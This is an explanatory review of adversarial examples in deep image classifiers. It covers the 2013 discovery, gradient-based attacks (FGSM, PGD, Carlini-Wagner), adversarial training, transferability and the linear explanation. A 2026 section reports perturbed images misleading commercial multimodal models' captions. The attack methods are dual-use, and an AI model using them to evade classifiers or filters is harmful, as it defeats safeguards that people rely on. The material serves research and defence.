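# Adversarial examples in deep networks: the 2013 discovery, the proposed explanations, and the claims that some architectures resist them

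## Classifiers, small perturbations and how attacks compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person sees no relevant difference. Typically, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small to notice, and the network then puts it in an unrelated class. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a pig misclassified as an airliner. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. Researchers have since disagreed about why it happens and tried many ways to eliminate it. Some methods change how a network learns. Others replace its output layer, activation function or whole architecture, and their proponents claim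 that the new design resists small perturbations without special training.

### Images, networks and gradients

A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a list of $hw$ numbers, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. A classifier's input is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per number, and this space usually has many dimensions.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of images:

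- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked an ImageNet network whose inputs have 268,203 numbers each.

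A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

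$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The network's predicted class for an image $x$, written $C(x)$, is the one with the largest probability, which is also the one with the largest logit.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, $L$. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is near zero when this probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The same procedure, backpropagation, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change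 the image so that the loss increases. Attacking an ordinary network takes little computation because it uses the same procedure as training.

### How small is small

Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$. An adversarial example for $x$, within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, is an image $x' = x + \delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \ne y.$$

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give roughly this definition and note that papers differ on whether the network must classify the original $x$ correctly. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, require that it does. This requirement seems right, since without it an image the network already misclassifies would count as an adversarial example of itself, with a perturbation of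 zero. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't alter the true class, and it uses the norm $\|\cdot\|$, rather than a human observer, to approximate what people can see.

The two most common measures of a perturbation's size are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so an L-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so under an L2 limit a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

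The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the L-infinity norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full eight levels, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

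Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for both norms, which has helped make such settings conventional. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that attacks at 8/255 alter the data so strongly that even simple detection algorithms identify the altered images almost perfectly. A broader complaint is that real attackers have no reason to stay inside a norm ball and can rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is "highly limited". They keep it because it is exact enough for an experiment to refute a claim, and because a model that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Resisting the bounded changes, however, does not show that a model would resist realistic ones.

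### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must make the network output a chosen wrong class $t$, so that $C(x') = t$. Targeted attacks are harder, and every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that attack papers tend to report targeted results and defence papers tend to report untargeted ones, because in each case that is the stronger claim.

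An attack's success depends on how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradients. A transfer attack needs none of these. The attacker computes an adversarial example on another network, often one trained for the same task, and submits it to the target. The error often carries over, though transfer attacks are less reliable than direct ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured the gap in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist perturbations. A white-box attack cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy with ordinary training.

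Researchers who test a defence normally give the attacker white-box access. They follow a principle from cryptography that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on keeping its design secret.

### One step, many steps, and the smallest change

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

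$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The attacker raises a pixel value by $\varepsilon$ if increasing it would raise the loss, and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ if increasing it would reduce the loss. Almost every value changes by the maximum allowed, and the computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The step is the best possible one if the loss is a linear function of the image, and Goodfellow and colleagues built a general explanation of adversarial examples on this idea of linearity.

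Deep networks are not exactly linear, and over a distance of $\varepsilon$ the gradient at the starting point can become a poor guide. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a fresh gradient at each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original so that it is exactly $\varepsilon$ away. Implementations also clip values to the range from 0 to 1 so that the result remains a valid image. For the L2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it is longer. The method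 is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as descending on the negative loss. Many versions run the attack from several random starting points inside the budget, since the search can get stuck.

Attacks on undefended networks need few steps. Doldo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and the median image needed three steps. They started from the unmodified image, so three steps changed each pixel value by at most three levels out of 255. On defended networks, attacks on some images succeed only after thousands of steps, and researchers have long recommended a thousand or more for a serious test.

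Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and searches inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that works, as the first attack of 2013 had also done with an optimiser called L-BFGS. In their L2 attack they choose a target class $t$ and minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

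The first term penalises distance, and the second penalises failure to reach the target class. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term is positive as long as some other logit exceeds the target's, and it reaches zero when none does. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds all others by that margin, which gives a more confident error. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If $c$ is too small, the search barely changes the original image, and if it is too large, the search moves almost directly towards the target class and distance has little effect. Carlini and Wagner found a suitable $c$ for each image with 20 rounds of binary search, each running 10,000 steps of an optimiser. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, they wrote the new image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and searched over $w$, which can take any value.

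Using logits in $f$ rather than softmax probabilities matters a good deal. When a network is confident, the softmax probability of a wrong class hardly responds to small changes in the image. For one objective built on the probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single $c$ works for both. Across the seven objectives they compared, the best found changes about a third the size of those found by the worst, and the cross-entropy loss that earlier work favoured did badly. In one extreme case, they made the ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

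### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Ideally, one would also report the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, but brute force normally can't compute this for a network of useful size. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives nearly $10^{3780}$ candidate images around a single picture. Exact methods that avoid listing every candidate exist, but they also require too much computation for large networks.

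Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Researchers therefore test networks with attacks, which are directed searches for failures. Papers report robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried.

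Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check by running the network, but a failed attack may have missed one that exists within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the single gradient sign step, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. If the attack is weak enough, the bound is useless. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

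A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's answer is proven to be correct and to stay the same under any perturbation within the budget. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that this figure holds against any attack within the budget, including ones not yet invented, whereas measured robust accuracy covers only the attacks tested. Some certificates have a small, controlled chance of error. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the classifier in effect takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and the lower bound holds with a probability that the tester sets in advance.

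Suppose a network classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack then fools it on 400 of those, and a proof shows that no allowed perturbation can fool it on 300 of the remaining 470. Its clean accuracy is 87%, its robust accuracy 47% and its certified accuracy 30%. The true robust accuracy is between 30% and 47%, a range that a better attack would narrow from above and a better proof from below.

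### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to put the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the data as they come. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses the perturbation after the weights are set, with full knowledge of them. In practice, each round of training takes a batch of images, runs an attack on the current network to approximate the inner maximum, and then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their original labels. Each update slightly changes the network, so the attack has to start again in the next round.

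Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training, with equal weight on clean images and on images from the gradient sign method. How well this works depends heavily on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained only on single-step examples learns to handle those examples but has no resistance to projected gradient descent. Training on examples from projected gradient descent worked far better. The online tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports that in a small MNIST demonstration at a budget of 0.1, this kind of training cut the error rate under attack from 71% to 2.8%, and that the rate hardly changed under other gradient attacks.

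CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy on it with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%, but the network still classified 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack at 8/255. Adversarial training with a seven-step inner attack also needs about eight forward and backward passes for every one in ordinary training.

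## The 2013 discovery and its experiments

Christian Szegedy, who worked at Google, and six co-authors came across adversarial examples while studying what trained networks represent internally. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports two findings. Researchers had been interpreting individual units by looking at the images that activate each one most. The first finding is that random combinations of units pick out equally coherent sets of images.

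The second finding came from searching for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's answer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, recount that Szegedy's group expected large changes to the background or to the shape of the object. The changes were almost invisible. This was surprising because most people assumed that a network able to classify new photographs would give the same answer for two nearly identical copies of one photograph.

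### The search for the nearest misclassified image

For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $t$, the group wanted the shortest perturbation that produces that class and leaves a valid image:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m.$$

Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they replaced the first condition with a penalty:

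$$\min_\delta \; c\,|\delta| + L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m.$$

The loss takes the wrong class $t$ as its label. A constant $c$ multiplies the distance to balance it against the loss, and the group tried a range of values for each image. They describe looking for the smallest $c$ for which the network classifies the result as $t$, but a larger $c$ penalizes distance more, so the closest image comes from the largest such $c$.

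For each value of $c$ they ran a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is an optimiser that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the loss curves. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped. A network's loss isn't, so the distances they report are upper bounds on the true minimum.

Those bounds were fairly tight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared the same L-BFGS method with a new attack, also called DeepFool, on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The new attack repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. DeepFool's perturbations were between about 4% and 23% shorter. The difference in speed was larger. On one CIFAR-10 network, L-BFGS took over 50 seconds per image and DeepFool took 1.1.

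### Digits, photographs and a linear classifier

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues tested small networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), and three linear softmax classifiers with no hidden layers. On ImageNet, they tested AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They also tested QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on about ten million unlabeled YouTube images, after adding a classifier for cars.

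Szegedy et al. (2013) measured the size of a perturbation as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, which were scaled from 0 to 1. For every image they tried, on every network, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

The two hidden-layer MNIST networks made no errors on their training images and about 1.6% on test images. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 and 0.065, or roughly 15 to 17 grey levels out of 255, reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

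An average change of only 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two levels out of 255, was enough to make AlexNet misclassify them. Szegedy and colleagues print a random selection of the altered images, all of which AlexNet classified as ostriches. The average change was about a ninth of that for the digit networks, but much of the difference comes from averaging over more pixels rather than from AlexNet being more fragile. An AlexNet input of 224 by 224 colour pixels has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit. Measured by L2 length, the average perturbation is about 2.5 for AlexNet and about 1.7 for MNIST.

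The paper's linear classifiers were also vulnerable, although it presents the effect as a property of deep networks. The one with the lightest weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, needed an average perturbation of 0.062, almost the same as the networks with hidden layers. So a classifier can have this weakness without depth or nonlinear hidden layers, and an explanation that depends on either can't be complete. Heavier weight decay raised the required perturbation to 0.10 and then 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

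The group also tried an early form of adversarial training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. On clean digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method only worked when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. The group didn't report whether the network had become harder to attack.

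### The same images fool other networks

To test whether each adversarial example depends on a quirk of one training run, Szegedy and colleagues fed the images made for each of the six MNIST classifiers to the other five.

How often the images fooled other models varied widely. Images made for one linear classifier fooled another 87.1% of the time, while images made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time and the autoencoder 2% of the time. Some of the higher figures are weaker evidence of transfer. The most heavily penalised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the 100-unit network, about the same as its 21.2% error rate on ordinary training images. The images that transferred best to the hidden-layer networks, at 47% and 48%, had perturbations of 0.14, more than twice the size needed for those networks' own adversarial examples.

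In a second, more convincing experiment, the group split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of unmodified test images. The group then altered the test images to fool each network and tested them on the other two, first with the original perturbations and then with every perturbation enlarged to a size of 0.1.

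| Test images altered to fool | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as found / enlarged | 100% / 100% | 26.2% / 98% | 5.9% / 43% |
| B, as found / enlarged | 6.25% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 5.1% / 22% |
| C, as found / enlarged | 8.2% / 27% | 8.2% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| Nothing (random noise of size 0.06 / 0.1) | 2.2% / 2.6% | 2.6% / 2.8% | 2.4% / 2.7% |

At their original size, the distortions made for A raised C's error to 5.9%, not far above the 2.4% from noise. When the distortions were enlarged, C's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. This makes sense if the two networks have similar but not identical boundaries. The search stops as soon as an image crosses A's boundary, and C's boundary would often lie a little further in the same direction.

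The table also suggests that shared data matter more than shared architecture. A's enlarged images fooled B, which was trained on the same digits, 98% of the time, and C, which had the same layer sizes, 43% of the time. This is weak evidence, because it is one comparison between three small networks. But A and C had no training images in common, so whatever they share must come from the kind of data or the way networks learn from it, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for that.

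### How far a network can magnify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to calculate how unstable a network could be. They used the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ and applies a ReLU, this factor is at most the operator norm $\|W\|$, the most that $W$ can stretch any vector, because a ReLU never moves two points further apart. Distances can grow at every layer, so the bounds multiply:

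$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|, \qquad L = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K,$$

where $\phi$ is the output of the last layer. For AlexNet they calculated 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Leaving aside the normalisation layers, the product is 792,792.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer stretches the first of two coordinates tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, yet the two layers together leave every input unchanged. A network reaches the bound only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. As Szegedy and colleagues point out, a large bound therefore doesn't show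 that adversarial examples exist.

A small bound rules out adversarial examples close to the input. If the correct class leads every other by a margin of $m$ in the logits, a perturbation $\delta$ must close that gap to change the answer. The difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$, so no perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can do it. With a margin of 10 and AlexNet's bound, the guaranteed distance is about 0.000009, far less than a one-level change in one pixel value. With $L = 1$ it would be about 7. The group suggested penalising large layer bounds during training, and later researchers built architectures that keep the constant small.

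### Rare but everywhere

The Lipschitz bounds don't explain why adversarial examples transfer. They also don't explain the more basic puzzle of how a network can classify 98% of new digits correctly when each of those digits has a nearly identical image that the network misclassifies.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability spread densely through the space of images, "much like the rational numbers". A rational number lies between any two real numbers, but a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, adversarial examples might lie close to nearly every test image yet almost never appear in a test set.

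The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true. A network's logits change continuously with the image, so if a wrong class has the strictly highest logit at one point, it also has the highest logit throughout a small ball around that point. The set of rational numbers has zero volume, unlike such a ball. In the noise experiments, random steps seldom landed on adversarial examples, but this would also happen if the errors filled large regions that only a few directions lead to. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for such regions a year later. Szegedy and colleagues had proposed the pockets only as a possible explanation, and said they didn't know how common such images were.

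### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

By 2013, security researchers had been deliberately fooling classifiers for about a decade. Biggio and Roli date this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers get past linear filters. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem soon after. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Spammers get past it by misspelling the words that most strongly indicate spam and adding words common in legitimate mail, while keeping the message readable.

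Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In early 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a malicious-PDF detector that used a support vector machine, a classifier that scores an input by comparing it with stored training examples. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity. But Biggio and Roli note that the attack was suited to linear classifiers.

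Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in September 2013, three months before Szegedy's paper appeared online. Their attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input and projects the result back whenever it exceeds a distance limit, much as projected gradient descent does. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) traces the idea of using that gradient to Golland's earlier work on "discriminative directions".

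An attacker who could add keywords to a malicious PDF, but not remove any, almost always got it past a linear support vector machine with five to ten additions. Biggio and colleagues also tried the attack without direct access to the target. They trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target and attacked the substitute. The altered files got past the target only slightly less often.

Small neural networks seemed much more robust at first because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was near zero and the attack stopped before making progress. The attack worked far better when the group added a term that moved the file towards typical legitimate ones. The initial failure was an early case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but an attack fails because it lacks a usable gradient.

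Biggio and Roli object to papers that date the start of the field to 2014, and they have a good case on method. Before Szegedy's paper came out, their group had published a transfer experiment and gradient attacks under a distance limit against nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues cite none of the earlier evasion work. Biggio and Roli themselves call Szegedy's finding a "parallel discovery" that began from different premises.

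The security papers had not shown that the change could be invisible. They limited its size, but the limit represented the attacker's effort or the need to keep a spam message readable, not what a person could see. The 2013 paper by Biggio's group includes an MNIST example in which a 3 is misclassified as a 7, but the total change allowed was enough to turn nearly 20 pixels from black to white. Biggio and Roli later described this as the first such attack on digits against nonlinear learners, though the target in that example was a linear support vector machine. Szegedy and colleagues first showed that accurate deep networks fail on photographs that look unchanged, and that separately trained networks share many of these failures.

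### Undefended models in 2026

Ordinary training still produces networks with the same weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a standard WideResNet-28-10, a widely used CIFAR-10 network, has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255.

Networks trained on far larger datasets are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that learns from unlabelled images. Fifty steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 3/255 reduced its accuracy from 94.89% to 0.00%. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), undefended versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, averaged about 3% to 6% accuracy over six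 datasets. Those attacks had a budget of 1/255, so they could change each colour value by at most one level.

Adversarial examples also still transfer between networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 models and found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. This fits the gap that Mądry and colleagues had measured on CIFAR-10.

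Commercial models that attackers can't inspect are also vulnerable. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that five openly available image encoders would represent each one like a different, chosen picture. They then asked commercial models to caption the altered photographs, and counted a success when a language model judged the caption close enough to that of the chosen picture. The attack succeeded on 36.8% of images with GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% with Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. The task was captioning rather than classification, and the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. In tests of a three-encoder version on open models, halving the budget reduced the success rate from 69.0% to 25.4%.

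## The linear explanation

A year after the first experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks misclassify slightly altered images because the networks are too linear, and that even a plain linear classifier has this weakness if its inputs have enough dimensions. Their explanation doesn't require adversarial examples to lie in rare pockets of the input space.

### Many small changes in one sum

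A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to an image $x$, the unit's output becomes

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

The attacker wants $w^\top\eta$ to be as large as possible while no entry of $\eta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lower every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, so that $\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Every term in the sum is then positive. With $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the output grows by

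$$w^\top\eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

Random noise of the same size shifts the weighted sum much less. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by $\varepsilon$. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the average shift is zero. If every weight has magnitude $m$, the variance of the shift is $n\varepsilon^2m^2$, so a typical shift is about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$.

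A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ inputs. Let $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which is less than two levels out of 255. The aligned change shifts the output by about 10.5 and the noise by about 0.03, a ratio of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388. Adding 10.5 to one logit multiplies that class's odds against any other class by more than 30,000.

This arithmetic fits the observation from 2013 that networks tolerate heavy noise but not tiny directed changes. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) compared random and directed changes of exactly equal size. They moved every value in 200 ImageNet photographs up or down by 0.02, about five levels. Random signs did not change the decisions of the four networks they tested. Signs from an attack on a single network lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 63.3%, and signs averaged over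 attacks on 270 other networks lowered it to 13.2%.

### From the dot product to the gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, although a deep network is not a single dot product, designers keep it close to linear because linear functions are easy to train. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even S-shaped units usually operate in the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight.

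If the loss is nearly linear around an image, its gradient takes the place of the weight vector, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method. The method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6%, and a single step at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised it to 99%.

They then tried the method on classifiers for all ten digits, again changing each pixel by at most 0.25. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, a much smaller change of 0.007 was enough to change the class predicted by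 GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network.

They also used the maxout network to test noise as a defence. When the network was trained on images with random noise added, its error under the gradient sign method was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, so the noise gave almost no protection. Noise seldom has a large dot product with the gradient, so very few of the noisy training images contain a harmful change. Training on images from the gradient sign method itself cut the error to 17.9%.

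The success of a single-step attack is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem. It shows that the gradient gives a direction that leads to misclassification, but the network's function can curve considerably along that direction and still assign the final input to the wrong class.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that the linear explanation holds for two-layer networks with random weights. When the input is scaled to length $\sqrt{n}$, the output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{n}$. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output, although the step is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as the input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU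 Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends it to other activation functions. The result fails for very deep random networks, which compute an almost constant function. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay this close to linear after training.

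### Directions rather than pockets

If adversarial examples come from adding up many small changes, they should fill broad regions, because any perturbation that is large enough and lines up well enough with the gradient will work. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving one MNIST image of a 4 by increasing amounts $\varepsilon$ along the gradient sign direction and recording the ten logits. The logits followed straight lines with occasional bends, and once the image had crossed into a wrong class, it stayed misclassified over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This is only one image, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are scattered finely among correctly classified inputs, as the rational numbers are among the reals.

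A linear function also gives more extreme outputs far from the training data. The group fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to a maxout network, which assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98.35% of them.

Broad regions would help explain transfer, because a direction that harms one network would have a fair chance of harming another. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their answers, to see whether errors peculiar to each network would cancel out. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack was computed on all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it was computed on only one.

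Networks also often give the same wrong answer. The group proposed that every network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier has much the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on. They tested this with adversarial examples made on a deep maxout network. A linear softmax classifier gave the same wrong class as the maxout network for 54.6% of them. Among the examples that both models got wrong, they gave the same class for 84.6%. A network of radial basis units, which respond to distance from a stored point, gave the same class as the maxout network for 54.3% of the examples that both got wrong.

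If errors fell evenly over the nine wrong digits, two unrelated models would agree about 11% of the time, but the errors probably don't fall evenly. The maxout network chose 5 for 45.3% of its confident answers on pure noise, and a shared preference for certain digits would raise agreement even without shared weights. Still, one would expect the gap between 84.6% and 54.3% if a common linear component caused many of the transferable errors. Goodfellow and colleagues said that it doesn't account for all of them.

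Strong evidence that direction matters came from *Universal adversarial perturbations*, in which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on most images. Their algorithm starts from zero and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that succeeds, then projects the total back inside the budget.

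Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, one for each of six ImageNet networks, changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most ten levels out of 255. The perturbation for VGG-19 also changed the labels of 53.6% to 73.5% of the photographs on the other five networks. Since the same perturbation works on tens of thousands of images, an image's exact position in input space can't matter very much.

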